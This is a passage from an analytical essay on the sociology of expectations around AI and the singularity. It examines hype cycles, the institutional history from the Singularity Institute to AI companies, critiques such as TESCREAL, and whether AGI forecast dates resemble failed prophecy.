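Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, argued that promises matter most before a technology reaches the market, when its backers can't yet show that it is useful but still have to keep the investment coming. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, gave the new field one of its standard introductions. Put together, work in this field describes a cycle:

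1. Someone promises that a future technology will do something important. Nobody can test a product that doesn't exist, so backers have to judge the promise and the people making it.
2. The promise attracts attention, which brings in money and recruits.
3. The money pays for organizations and careers that depend on the promise staying believable.
4. Those organizations repeat the promise, partly to raise more money, and newcomers learn it as a fact about the field.
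5. Rivals and governments join in because they fear being left behind, and their arrival makes the promise look more believable still.

Institutions can sustain a forecast without anyone lying. Harro van Lente, who helped to found the sociology of expectations, described how a promise can turn into a requirement. Once enough people accept that something can be done, anyone who isn't working on it has to explain why not. Most of this happens outside official forecasting exercises. Van Lente (2012) pointed out in *Navigating foresight in a sea of expectations* that people in science and technology also produce and pass on expectations informally.

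The cycle can break down. Joly and Le Renard (2021) note that a technological promise may take decades to come true, and that its backers are tempted to oversell it because they need to convince several audiences at once. The delay can then produce cycles of hype and disappointment. The Expectations Network, which researchers set up in 2002, cites stem cells and nanotechnology as fields that relied on visionary claims, and says that early hype often far exceeds the results.

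Audétat (2022), in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention*, asks why pessimistic stories about AI have done so well in the media, and argues that a vision's popularity is closely connected with how research is directed and funded. If so, frightening forecasts can sustain the cycle of publicity and funding as well as hopeful ones can.

A promise can also help to make itself true, which Alvial-Palavicino (2015), in *The Future as Practice*, calls a "performative effect". The usual example is Moore's law, on which Kurzweil relies heavily. The law held for decades partly because chip makers planned their research around the expected doubling, and each invested enough to keep up on the assumption that its rivals would.

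Moore's law makes it harder to use this sociology to debunk the singularity. The cycle operated and the people who repeated the forecast had money at stake, yet the forecast was right. Belief can attract effort and investment, but these can't achieve something impossible. The sociology therefore explains why a forecast persists without much evidence, but doesn't settle whether the evidence will eventually come.

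### From the Singularity Institute to the AI companies

Yudkowsky and his co-founders set up the Singularity Institute in 2000 with a promise but no product. From 2006 the institute held yearly Singularity Summits, where Kurzweil and other believers spoke alongside academics and investors. Peter Thiel, an early investor in Facebook, was one of its main donors. In 2010 Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who were founding DeepMind, spoke at the Summit and used it to meet Thiel, who became one of their first backers. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and worry about Google's lead was one reason Altman, Musk and others founded OpenAI the next year. Altman has since credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind raise money and with influencing the decision to start OpenAI.

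This history matches the cycle closely, including the part about rivals. But Hassabis and Legg already believed in powerful AI before the Summit, which gave them access to someone willing to pay for it. The case is also one that a historian would choose because it succeeded. Many other groups have held conferences about an astonishing future without comparable results.

Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University in 2008. Despite its name, it is mainly a business that offers courses and events, many of them for executives, on technologies it calls exponential. Because it charges for these courses, it has a financial reason to keep teaching that technology is exponential.

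The Singularity Institute handed its Summits over to Singularity University in 2012, and soon afterwards dropped "Singularity" from its name to concentrate on research into AI safety. Yudkowsky had turned from hastening superintelligence to making it safe years earlier. An organization that only wanted to protect its original promise would be unlikely to have made these changes. But the underlying forecast survived, because an institute needs people to expect an intelligence explosion just as much whether it is trying to prevent a catastrophic one or bring about a good one.

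### How the forecast came to look inevitable

In *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), Georgetown University political scientists Fisher and Severini examine the forecast's history and argue that disputes over whether AI will transform society are mostly about history and philosophy, though they look like disputes about technology. They call those who expect this transformation "transformationalists" and those who doubt it "skeptics". Strong transformationalists consider it inevitable, while weak ones consider it only likely. Strong skeptics think long-range predictions of this kind are worthless or a distraction. Weak skeptics are willing to make them but expect slower growth.

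Fisher and Severini's first case is the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction to a general "Law of Acceleration". He later applied the law to thought and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In a 1983 article, Vinge was more certain that the singularity would come than of how, which he said was "not important". His 1993 paper added human rivalry as a cause, and Fisher and Severini regard this as the template for much that followed.

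Kurzweil then tried to answer the objection that exponential growth always ends. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve, growing slowly, then fast, and then levelling off. But he argues that a new technology takes over as the old one flattens, so the whole series keeps rising exponentially. He extends this pattern from computer chips back to the Big Bang, treating it as the direction of cosmic history, and has called the singularity "our destiny".

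In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom set aside Vinge's and Kurzweil's reasoning and turned to surveys of experts, from which he concluded that human-level machine intelligence would probably arrive by mid-century. Fisher and Severini object that the surveys brought the same thinking back in, so that an assumption of the movement was presented as expert opinion. Only 31 per cent of the people contacted for the main survey responded, and about 68 per cent of respondents came from conferences that the survey's creators had run. People who attend such conferences are more likely than others to take the idea seriously.

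The figures show that the sample was unrepresentative, but not where the respondents got their dates. Fisher and Severini claim only that the influence is likely. People who study a subject closely may attend conferences about it and also be right about it.

Fisher and Severini think that more recent authors use different vocabulary but are just as certain. Altman wrote in 2021 of "Moore's Law for everything" and an "unstoppable" future. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who went on to run Microsoft AI, distances himself from the singularity in his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*. He explains growth by demand, falling costs and companies' incentives, as a social scientist might. But he also writes as if technology had a momentum of its own that nobody could stop. In Fisher and Severini's view, he still describes a destiny, but attributes it to technology instead of the cosmos.

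Skeptics have made forecasting errors too. Theodore Modis, whose research supplied much of the data in *The Singularity Is Near*, has argued for years that Kurzweil mistakes the middle of an S-curve for an exponential. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about when the curve will level off. Modis once fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72 per cent, but in the United States it has reached about 92 per cent. He had presented the figure as a rough notion, so this is a small failure, but it illustrates how a forecaster can choose the shape of the curve first and then find data to fit it.

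Fisher and Severini reduce the disagreement to three questions that they think science can't settle: whether non-biological intelligence is possible and recognizable, how far ahead anyone can sensibly predict technology, and what path technological growth will take. For the last they compare the growth of bottlenecks (B), the obstacles that hold up further progress, with the growth of innovations (I) that overcome them:

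- If B > I, progress stagnates.
- If B = I, it continues at a steady rate.
- If B < I, each innovation makes the next one easier, and the result is a singularity.

They doubt the last outcome, citing the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues, who found in 2020 that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years. Clark referred to the same decline in Bangkok, but as something that AI would reverse. The figure describes research before any intelligence explosion, and people who expect one expect AI to supply enormous numbers of researchers. Growth can stay steady while each researcher produces less if the number of researchers keeps rising.

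Their list of what a transformationalist must prove also seems too long. It includes exponential progress in technology and a historical process that stays much the same over the long term. Kurzweil's argument depends on both, but a person could expect AGI because of what AI systems have done over the past five years, without any view about coal or the Big Bang.

### How inevitability narrows the choices

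Fisher and Severini's main practical worry is that the belief that AGI is inevitable reinforces itself. If AGI does become inevitable, they write, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was.

Suppose two companies would both prefer a joint halt to a race, but each would rather race than let the other build superintelligence alone. If each thinks the other might stop, an agreement is worth seeking. If each is certain that superintelligence will arrive even if it stops, it sees stopping only as losing and no longer considers a joint halt. Both companies then race to build it first, and an observer concludes that the forecast was correct.

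Fisher and Severini recommend doubt as the remedy, since governments and others who see how uncertain the forecast is might feel freer to act. This could help a little, but a company that puts the chance of superintelligence at only one in five may still race if the winner would gain a decisive advantage. Doubt in one place also does little while rivals elsewhere still believe. The two companies in the example need a way to verify that the other has stopped, and they could want one even if both were certain that superintelligence is possible. The belief that nobody can coordinate removes the choice, and a person can reject that belief without rejecting the technical forecast.

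### Who gains authority

*The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan's December 2025 essay in the magazine Noema, focuses more on power. O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, describes a "manufacture of inevitability" in which repetition gives speculation "the weight of destiny". He argues that when people accept that AGI is coming anyway, they stop asking whether anyone should build it.

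In O'Sullivan's account, the heads of AI companies benefit most. By warning of a catastrophe while building the technology that might cause it, they become the people governments have to consult. Company researchers who work on preventing extinction also help their employers, because ordinary regulation looks trivial beside such work. Universities set up centres to study AI risk and attract industry funding. Movements benefit too, including effective altruism, whose members try to do as much good as possible by calculation. They have funded research on AI risk and taken positions in government. O'Sullivan quotes Jason Matheny, a former head of an American intelligence research agency, on the "low-hanging fruit" such posts offer to people who want influence.

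He thinks the losers are people whom existing systems harm. His examples include Amazon warehouse workers under algorithmic supervision and content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, who look at violent material all day. He also argues that citizens lose their say when executives present the future of AI as a technical matter. People who speak of "alignment", the problem of making AI do what people want, assume that superhuman AI will exist and that the problem is for engineers to solve.

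O'Sullivan is persuasive about the authority of experts. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence warning that AI might cause human extinction. Within two weeks, UN Secretary-General António Guterres responded by urging the world to take "scientists and experts" seriously. Fisher and Severini use the same episode to show how a divided profession can look united to outsiders.

His claim that attention to superintelligence takes attention away from present harms is weaker. It holds only if present harms would have received more attention had superintelligence received less, and he gives no comparison over time or between countries to show this. By his own account, the European Union's AI Act regulates present harms and has a section on more distant risks, and President Biden's executive order on AI covered civil rights and labour as well as the most capable models. Governments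 neglected warehouse workers before anyone in government had heard of AGI, and they may still neglect them for reasons unrelated to it.

### The TESCREAL thesis

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres offer a more ambitious explanation, that a family of ideologies drives the race to build AGI. They call this family TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Extropianism was a transhumanist movement of the 1990s that stressed endless progress, and modern cosmists look forward to intelligence spreading through the universe. Rationalism here means the online community around Yudkowsky. Longtermism is the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions now.

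Their paper appeared in 2024. According to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Gebru and Torres drew on the writings of leading figures, on investigative journalism about projects and money, and on histories of eugenics. They argue that the seven ideologies have four things in common:

- They descend from transhumanism, which twentieth-century eugenicists developed, and many of the same people belong to several of them.
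- They combine hopes of utopia with fears of apocalypse.
- Their followers include people with the discriminatory attitudes of the early eugenicists, visible above all in a preoccupation with IQ.
- They have great influence in the technology industry.

As evidence about money, Gebru and Torres list current and former billionaires who hold some of these views or share the utopian vision behind them, including Musk, Thiel, Altman, Andreessen, Jaan Tallinn, Dustin Moskovitz, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried. They say these billionaires have together given tens of billions of dollars to the movements in the bundle. Gebru and Torres conclude that a system meant to do everything is inherently unsafe, because nobody can design tests for a product without a defined use, and that engineers should build systems with limited purposes.

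The movements do share people and funding, as the history of the Singularity Institute illustrates. This shows contact between them, but to show that the ideology drives the race to build AGI, critics would also need evidence that the race would be slower without it. That seems plausible for the early years, when AGI had no commercial prospects and few people other than believers would pay for it. It is less plausible for later years. O'Sullivan puts Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at 13 billion dollars, and competition with Google gave Microsoft a reason to invest that did not depend on beliefs about the far future.

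The most common objection is that the acronym lumps opponents together. Ozy Brennan, writing in a magazine close to effective altruism, complained that Gebru and Torres treat very different philosophies as a single movement. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist website LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh called the thesis a left-wing conspiracy theory because some of the grouped ideas contradict one another.

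The opponents disagree sharply. Andreessen has written that those who warn about AI are either "naive ideologues" or "self-interested opportunists", and that slowing AI down would lead to deaths. Yudkowsky wants the companies to stop. If a theory places both men in one movement, we can't predict from membership whether a follower will build AGI or campaign against it.

Gebru and Torres argue that utopia and apocalypse are "two sides of the same coin". Both camps assume that AGI would decide humanity's fate, which makes pursuing or controlling it look more important than anything else. This argument fits people who fear AGI and build it anyway, but not those who want nobody to build it. They share Andreessen's factual belief about AGI but disagree with him about whether to build it.

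The eugenics argument is also less important to the thesis than its prominence suggests. Some early transhumanists, including Julian Huxley, were eugenicists, and if their attitudes persist, that is a serious criticism of the people who hold them. But investors can fund AGI without knowing this history. Gebru and Torres concede that not everyone who works on AGI holds these views, and the ideology explains less of that work if many people do it without sharing them.

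DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, has a web page called *The TESCREAL Bundle* that presents the paper as an explanation of how AGI became a dominant goal in AI. Critics of the forecast also have institutes, funders and reputations. If an organization's backing counted against a claim, it would count against the TESCREAL thesis as well as the singularity forecast.

### Technological salvation

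The science writer Adam Becker covers many of the same people in his book *More Everything Forever*, but he focuses more on their hopes than on their ancestry. In *What AI debates have to do with alchemy* (Farrell, 2026), a review first published in *Lawfare*, the political scientist Henry Farrell explains that the book is about the idea of AI and contains little about AI as a working technology.

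Becker describes a confidence that technology can cure every ill, and a single picture of the future as immortal life in space with unlimited energy. Yudkowsky, Vinge and Kurzweil built this picture from analytic philosophy and science fiction long before ChatGPT, and a loose community centred on the San Francisco Bay Area has argued over it ever since. Becker thinks its promise of salvation is politically harmful, because people who expect technology to remove all limits have less reason to face the problems of living within them and overlook the variety of choices those limits leave open.

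Farrell traces this through effective altruism. Its supporters began by asking which charities save the most lives, and recommended unglamorous measures such as mosquito nets. Some of its philosophers then argued that future people count as much as present ones. They reasoned that if humanity might have quadrillions of descendants, even a tiny change in the odds of reaching that future outweighs almost any present good. In Farrell's summary, two of these philosophers, Toby Ord and William MacAskill, came to see climate change as a minor setback in human history compared with AI. This reasoning works only if the promised future is very large, so the belief in technological salvation is also the source of the numbers that make AI the top priority.

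Farrell compares the pursuit of AGI to alchemy. The Holy Roman Emperor Rudolf II spent his realm's money on a search for the philosopher's stone, which was supposed to bring riches and endless life. In the same way, Farrell argues, rulers now listen to people who promise AGI. He says the Biden administration staked national security on AGI being close, and that Donald Trump's government and friendly Gulf states apparently expect AI to give them control.

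Rudolf's alchemists had a promise, a patron and expert reputations, and they completed every stage of the cycle except delivery, which makes them the opposite case to Moore's law. The comparison shows that people can spend money and sincere effort for generations on something impossible, but it doesn't show that AGI is more like the philosopher's stone than like a faster chip. AI companies already sell products that perform some of the promised tasks, whereas no alchemist ever made even a little gold. The comparison fits the hopes of raising the dead and living forever much better, because the companies have produced no results on either.

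### A survey in Switzerland

The expectation has spread beyond California. The Swiss public broadcaster SRF reports on a recent study by the media scholar Michael Latzer in which 45 per cent of Swiss internet users said they believed in a future superintelligence. Among regular ChatGPT users, 25 per cent expected this technology to make it possible to overtake biological evolution. Latzer fears that such beliefs can displace critical judgement and that people who question technological progress risk being treated as heretics.

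SRF's article doesn't give the survey's sample size, question wording or year, all of which affect how much the figures mean. The wording matters most because "believing in" something, in German as in English, can mean having faith in it or merely expecting it to exist. Someone who thinks computers will probably outperform people at most tasks by 2100 could say yes, and so could someone who expects a machine to lead humanity to paradise. If the questionnaire offered a statement to agree with, some people will have agreed out of politeness or because they had never thought about it.

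The two percentages refer to different groups, so the gap between them does not indicate how many believers in superintelligence also expect to leave biology behind. The answers show that the idea has become familiar and acceptable to a large minority. They do not show that using ChatGPT makes people believe, since believers may be keener to use it. To find out whether the idea works as a belief system for that minority, a researcher would have to ask how confident they are, when they expect it to happen, whether it has changed any of their plans and what would change their minds.

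### Marketing and sincere belief

A simpler explanation is that the forecast is advertising. According to SRF's article, developers deliberately play on associations with the divine, because anyone who claims to be building a system as powerful as God will easily find investors. O'Sullivan writes of OpenAI that "that is really what all this is about — profit". Andreessen sees a commercial motive in warnings about AI too, saying that chief executives issue them to obtain regulations that keep out competitors.

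The companies benefit from the forecast. A business with no clear route to profit can justify an enormous valuation if investors think it is making the last invention humanity will need. But explaining the forecast as marketing also requires that people would not make it without that benefit, which can be tested.

Belief in the singularity appeared well before the money did, which counts against the claim that money produced it. Good published his argument in 1965, and Yudkowsky founded an institute on the idea when there was almost nothing to sell. O'Sullivan's own history also counts against the claim, because he says the idea spread through a movement whose donors gave their money away.

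If the explanation is right, people should also stop repeating the forecast when they no longer benefit from it. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped to make modern AI possible, left Google in May 2023 because of his fears about AI and signed the extinction warning the same month. Google was one of the companies that the supposed advertising was meant to help. A resignation is better evidence than a statement because the person gives something up, though a famous scientist near the end of his career gives up less than a junior one would.

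Statements by people who stay are harder to interpret. A warning about AI's danger is also a claim about its power, so it can help sell the product in a way that a warning about most products would not. Hubinger's estimate of the odds of extinction could therefore come from an honest researcher or from a clever publicist. Marks's remark that alarmed researchers carry on because of competition is more informative, because a publicist would rather hide that conflict between belief and conduct.

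O'Sullivan's main evidence on the other side is the crisis at OpenAI in November 2023. The board dismissed Altman over doubts about his candour. Employees whom the company had recruited with talk of saving humanity threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. Within days Altman was back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board. O'Sullivan concludes that "it was never about saving humanity". The episode does show that commercial interest was stronger than that mission when the two conflicted, but it does not show that nobody believed in the mission. The directors also acted against the company's commercial interest, although the reason they gave was honesty, not superintelligence.

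People can easily be sincere about forecasts that also benefit them, partly because of who applies for jobs in AI. People who think that AI will transform the world want to work on it, and people who think the idea is silly mostly go elsewhere. A company can therefore fill up with believers without persuading or paying anyone to believe. This would also explain why the loudest forecasts come from those who build the systems, a pattern O'Sullivan takes as a sign of calculation.

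Once hired, employees have reasons not to look too hard for objections, because their salaries, shares and friendships all depend on the company's importance. Most don't lie, but they may check a welcome argument less carefully than an unwelcome one. Hinton has been unusually frank about this kind of influence, though in his case it is mood rather than money. He told an interviewer that optimists and pessimists about AI differ mainly in temperament, and that he is "mildly depressed".

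The people who form the belief may not be the people who profit from it. A researcher may publish an honest estimate, a communications team may promote it because it makes the company sound important, and an investor who doubts it may still buy shares because he expects it to impress other investors.

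## Whether the predicted dates behave like failed prophecy

Critics who compare the singularity to religion often add that its prophets keep getting the date wrong. The Scientific American blog post *Singularity Schtick* mocks the "Singularity" cult and Kurzweil's "sci-tech prophecies". Mind Matters' *Failed Prophecies of the Big “AI Takeover” Come at a Cost* (2021) repeats a 1970 forecast that a machine with the general intelligence of an average person would exist in "three to eight years". *Life* magazine attributed the forecast to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who later said the magazine had misquoted him.

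Singularity forecasts would resemble failed prophecy if forecasters placed the event conveniently within their own lifetimes, postponed it when the date passed, and believed in it just as firmly afterwards. Researchers should be able to check for these patterns. A wrong date alone is not enough, since engineers often miss deadlines too.

### Forecasts and the forecaster's lifetime

In 1993 Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab gave a talk about people who had publicly predicted mind uploading. According to her colleague Rodney Brooks, she plotted the date each had given against the year he would turn seventy, and the two matched every time. In *The Maes-Garreau Point*, Kevin Kelly turned this into a law, named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the lifetime of the person making them.

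The evidence behind the law was thin. Maes didn't keep her data, so Kelly collected predictions of the singularity himself. Only half of the predicted dates fell within the forecaster's lifetime, even on the generous assumption that he would live to 100. The law as Kelly worded it is also easy to satisfy. A 40-year-old who expects superhuman AI in 25 years fits it even if she has never thought about her own death.

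A stricter version of the criticism is that the dates cluster near the end of the forecaster's life, just in time to save him from death. Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tested this in *How We're Predicting AI*. Two researchers at the Singularity Institute, Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, had searched the literature since 1950 and collected 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint if someone gave a range and the median if the prediction came from a group. He had to use his judgement for phrases such as "during this century".

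Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 of the predictions. Only 12 of these, or 22 per cent, put AI within five years before or after the forecaster's expected death. If the predictions had been spread evenly from thirty years before that death to thirty years after it, about a sixth would have fallen within those five years on either side by chance.

AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, later cleaned up the collection. It removed duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and added some missing predictions, leaving 65 in total. If people tend to predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, older forecasters should predict shorter waits. But AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives the correlation between age and predicted wait as −0.017, practically zero. AI Impacts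 didn't rerun Armstrong and Sotala's analysis on the cleaned data, so this is a second test, not a replication.

The strict version therefore seems to be wrong about human-level AI. But AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* points out that it could still be right about uploading and the singularity, because those might save the forecaster's life and human-level AI by itself would not. Nobody seems to have tested this on a decent sample.

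Kurzweil, who was born in 1948, illustrates the difference. He would be 97 at his predicted singularity in 2045, so that date is not convenient for him. But he also predicts "longevity escape velocity", the point at which medicine adds at least a year to people's remaining lives for every year that passes. In a 2024 talk quoted in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he said diligent people would reach it by 2029. He would then be 81, so this is the date that matters for his own survival, and it fits Maes's pattern well.

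### Always twenty years away

An old joke about AI is that it is always twenty years away. A forecaster who picks that distance can claim to be working on something important, and will probably have retired before anyone can check the prediction. Armstrong and Sotala found some support for the joke. Human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away in 21 of the 62 expert predictions and 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions.

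They were more troubled by the similarity between the two groups, which suggests that experts and amateurs guess in much the same way. The experts also disagreed with one another, often by fifty years. This is roughly what we would expect from research on expertise. People become good at judgements by making them repeatedly and quickly learning whether they were right, and nobody gets that feedback about a machine that doesn't exist yet.

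Armstrong and Sotala then looked at 15 predictions that had already failed. They found the same spread of time horizons as in the rest and concluded that newer predictions probably suffered from the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this inference doesn't work. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 forecasters split evenly between dates ten, twenty and thirty years ahead. By the end of 2010, all three of the 1980 dates would have failed, along with two from 1990 and one from 2000. Half of the failures would be ten-year predictions, although only a third of all predictions were. Short-range predictions are overrepresented among failures, so if the failures look like the full set, the newer predictions must differ from the older ones.

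AI Impacts also compared predictions made before and after 2000 and found that both groups gave dates a similar number of years away. This does count against the forecasters, because they seem to have taken little account of how much happened in computing between the two periods.

But a forecaster can reasonably keep predicting that human-level AI is the same number of years away. Suppose she thinks there is a 3 per cent chance of it arriving in any given year. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after *n* years is 0.97^*n*, which falls to one half at about *n* = 23. As long as she keeps her 3 per cent estimate, she'll say "about 23 years" whenever she is asked. She needs a reason to keep that estimate, though, because each year without human-level AI is some evidence that the true chance is lower.

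The collection is also weak evidence about AI researchers in general. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making organization, found that about 70 per cent of the individual forecasts it plotted came from the earliest AI scientists, from a close-knit group of futurists in the 1990s, or from people whom one man interviewed in 2011 and 2012. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect.

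Early optimism may have come mostly from people who liked making public predictions. The six predictions from before 1980 in the AI Impacts data all had unusually short timelines. But when Donald Michie surveyed 63 researchers in the early 1970s, their median answer was fifty years, longer than in most modern surveys. His questionnaire offered no option between twenty and fifty years, so the figure is rough. AI Impacts found that public statements generally give dates about a decade earlier than surveys of similar people.

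The Singularity Institute gathered these data itself and, under its new name, published the conclusion that such dates deserve little trust. This counts against the view that organizations with a stake in the singularity only repeat the promise.

### The dates on record

The best-known forecasters have postponed their dates less than the joke suggests.

| Forecaster | Year | What he expected | When | Position in late 2026 |
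|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not | By 2000 | Failed |
| Moravec | 1988 | A $1,000 computer with the brain's computing power | By 2030 | Roughly met, by his measure |
| Moravec | 1988 | Robots with human intelligence in common use | Within 50 years | Open until 2038 |
| Moravec | 1998 | Cheap hardware that matches the brain | In the 2020s | Roughly met, by his measure |
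| Vinge | 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Between 2005 and 2030 | Open |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | A computer with human-level intelligence | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | The singularity | 2045 | Open |

Good's date is the only one that has clearly failed. He lived until 2009, long enough to see it pass.

Between 1988 and 1998, Moravec moved his predicted date for brain-equivalent hardware slightly earlier, even though he had raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold, to about 100 trillion operations a second. A powerful graphics card now runs at roughly that speed. But he was forecasting computing capacity, and a computer with enough of it still needs the right software.

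Armstrong and Sotala criticize many forecasters for ignoring this gap. They distinguish "grind", progress that comes from steady work and money, from "insight", which needs a new idea. People predict grind fairly well, with Moore's law the prime example, but they predict insight badly. Armstrong and Sotala note that mathematicians seldom try to predict when anyone will solve a problem like the Riemann hypothesis.

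Vinge also wrote in 1993 that people would have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. Whether people had those means by 2023 depends on whether today's systems develop into superhuman intelligence. Vinge died in 2024 without changing his predicted range of dates.

Kurzweil has kept his predicted date of 2029 since 1999 rather than postponing it. This consistency isn't obviously to his credit, since he may have an excellent model or may not be changing his mind when he should.

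### Recent revisions

Newer forecasters change their dates often. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, leads the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* traces his median, the year by which he gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving. His median was about 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020, then moved to 2030 by the end of 2020, 2029 in 2021 and 2027 in December 2022. The first two figures are guesses based on the odds he gave for 2040, and the milestone he was forecasting changed slightly over the period.

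By late 2025 Kokotajlo was saying "around 2030", and in April 2026 the group moved its dates earlier again. A critic could point out that his median was about five years away in December 2022 and still about five years away three years later. Over the whole period, however, the distance shrank from about fifty years to about five.

Forecasts in surveys of AI researchers have mostly moved earlier. In the AI Impacts surveys, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2061 in 2016, about 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. These dates depend on how the question is worded. In *2022 AI expert survey results*, the combined forecast was 29 years among respondents who named a year for a given probability, and 46 years among those who gave a probability for a fixed number of years. This 17-year gap is larger than the widely reported 13-year drop between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.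 When respondents to the 2023 survey were asked when every occupation, rather than every task, would be automated, the median was 2116.

On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, users expected the first general AI system around the middle of the century when the question opened in 2020. By July 2026, their median forecast was October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave much later dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, from June 2026, the median expert forecast was 2050, and the median among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, was 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100 and are based on a demanding definition of it.

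These forecasters' dates are so far apart that most must be wrong by a wide margin. But the forecasters publish their revisions, such as a change from a 50 per cent chance by 2027 to a 50 per cent chance by 2030, and sometimes revise in the direction they don't want. Prophets who predict the end of the world don't usually do this.

### What believers do when a date passes

People who compare the singularity to a failed prophecy often have in mind *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. The book describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who believed she received messages from aliens. She predicted that a great flood would strike on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers beforehand.

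No saucers came. Early that morning Martin received a new message that the flood had been called off because the group had spread so much light. According to the book, believers who had avoided publicity now rushed to tell the newspapers. Festinger attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict. People who have given up jobs and friends for a belief can't easily admit that it was false, so they look for an excuse and try to win converts, whose agreement makes the belief feel true again.

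If this applied to the singularity, a missed date would make believers more fervent. The analogy depends on Festinger's account being accurate, and Thomas Kelly, an independent scholar, argues in *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025) that it is not. Kelly read Festinger's newly unsealed papers along with UFO magazines of the period.

He found that the group had looked for converts well before the flood was due, although the book claims that nobody did. Martin's most important follower, the physician Charles Laughead, had sent her prophecy to more than fifty editors and publishers, and a magazine printed it in September 1954. The researchers' own notes from before the predicted date describe "real proselytizing" of visiting teenagers.

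The researchers also helped to cause what they reported. Martin's followers treated Riecken as a spiritual authority, "Brother Henry". On the night itself, he openly criticized her first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken pretended to have lost his faith, which prompted Laughead to give a moving speech about why he could not let himself doubt. Riecken then went back in and declared that his doubts had gone, and Martin began to write the message that the group accepted as an explanation.

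The group soon broke up. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. She then taught for decades under another name. Her later followers compiled 24 volumes of teachings, in which Kelly found no defence of the flood prophecy. He also lists studies in which a failed prediction weakened belief or reduced recruiting in other groups, including Pentecostals, Baha'is and Jehovah's Witnesses.

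Kelly's case against the book's central claim looks strong, though it doesn't show that the believers became sceptics. The historian Aaron Gulyas says in The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* that Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to UFOs after the prophecy failed, and he doubts that flaws in one study seriously weaken the idea of cognitive dissonance. Kelly anticipates the first point, arguing that only belief in Martin's specific prophecy should count because her followers had believed in aliens before they met her.

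Both could be right, and the same distinction applies to the singularity. Dropping a date but keeping the general expectation is reasonable if the expectation has independent support, as Good's argument does to some extent, but not if the date was the only thing anyone could check.

Some movements outlive their predicted dates. The Seventh-day Adventists grew out of a group that expected Christ's return in 1844. Scholars used to think that movements normally survived failed prophecies, but Kelly (2023) disputes this in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*. He argues that researchers mostly study the survivors, since a group that collapsed in a week leaves little behind. Anyone who writes about singularity forecasters has the same problem, because people who expected AI in 1980 and then lost interest are harder to find than Kurzweil.

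### Kurzweil's curves

Kurzweil's defence, that his dates come from measurements, depends on how he drew his curves. On his blog The Technium, Kevin Kelly describes how Kurzweil took a metaphor for computers that design smarter computers and applied it much more widely. Kurzweil's most ambitious chart covers milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. It plots the time from each milestone to the next against how long ago the milestone happened, with both axes on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line that slopes down towards the present, and Kurzweil takes this as evidence that evolution and technology have been speeding up all along.

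The chart would look much the same even if milestones were not coming faster. If *t* is the age of a milestone and *g* is the gap before the next one, *g* can never be larger than *t*, because the next milestone is also in the past. If historians remember recent events in more detail, so that each milestone on their list is about half as old as the one before, then *g* = *t*/2 and log *g* = log *t* − log 2, which is a straight line. The gaps shrink to zero at *t* = 0, the date of the chart. A scholar in 1500 who remembered recent events in more detail in the same way would have drawn the same line, ending in 1500.

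Kurzweil answers the charge that he picked convenient events by pointing out that he used fifteen separate lists, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the astronomer Carl Sagan. This addresses that charge but doesn't remove the bias towards recent events, because all the compilers were looking back from roughly the same time. History may still have accelerated. Measurements taken the same way in every period, such as the amount of computing a dollar buys, avoid this bias, but they cover about a century rather than four billion years.

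Modis, who supplied much of Kurzweil's data, draws a different conclusion from it. In *The Singularity Myth* (2006), he recalls thinking he had discovered the subject himself before he found "a whole cult" around it. According to Singularity Weblog's *Ultimate Constraint and the Probability of Singularity*, he combined thirteen sources, including one of his own, and fitted an S-curve to the milestones instead of an exponential. On that curve, change was fastest around 1990.

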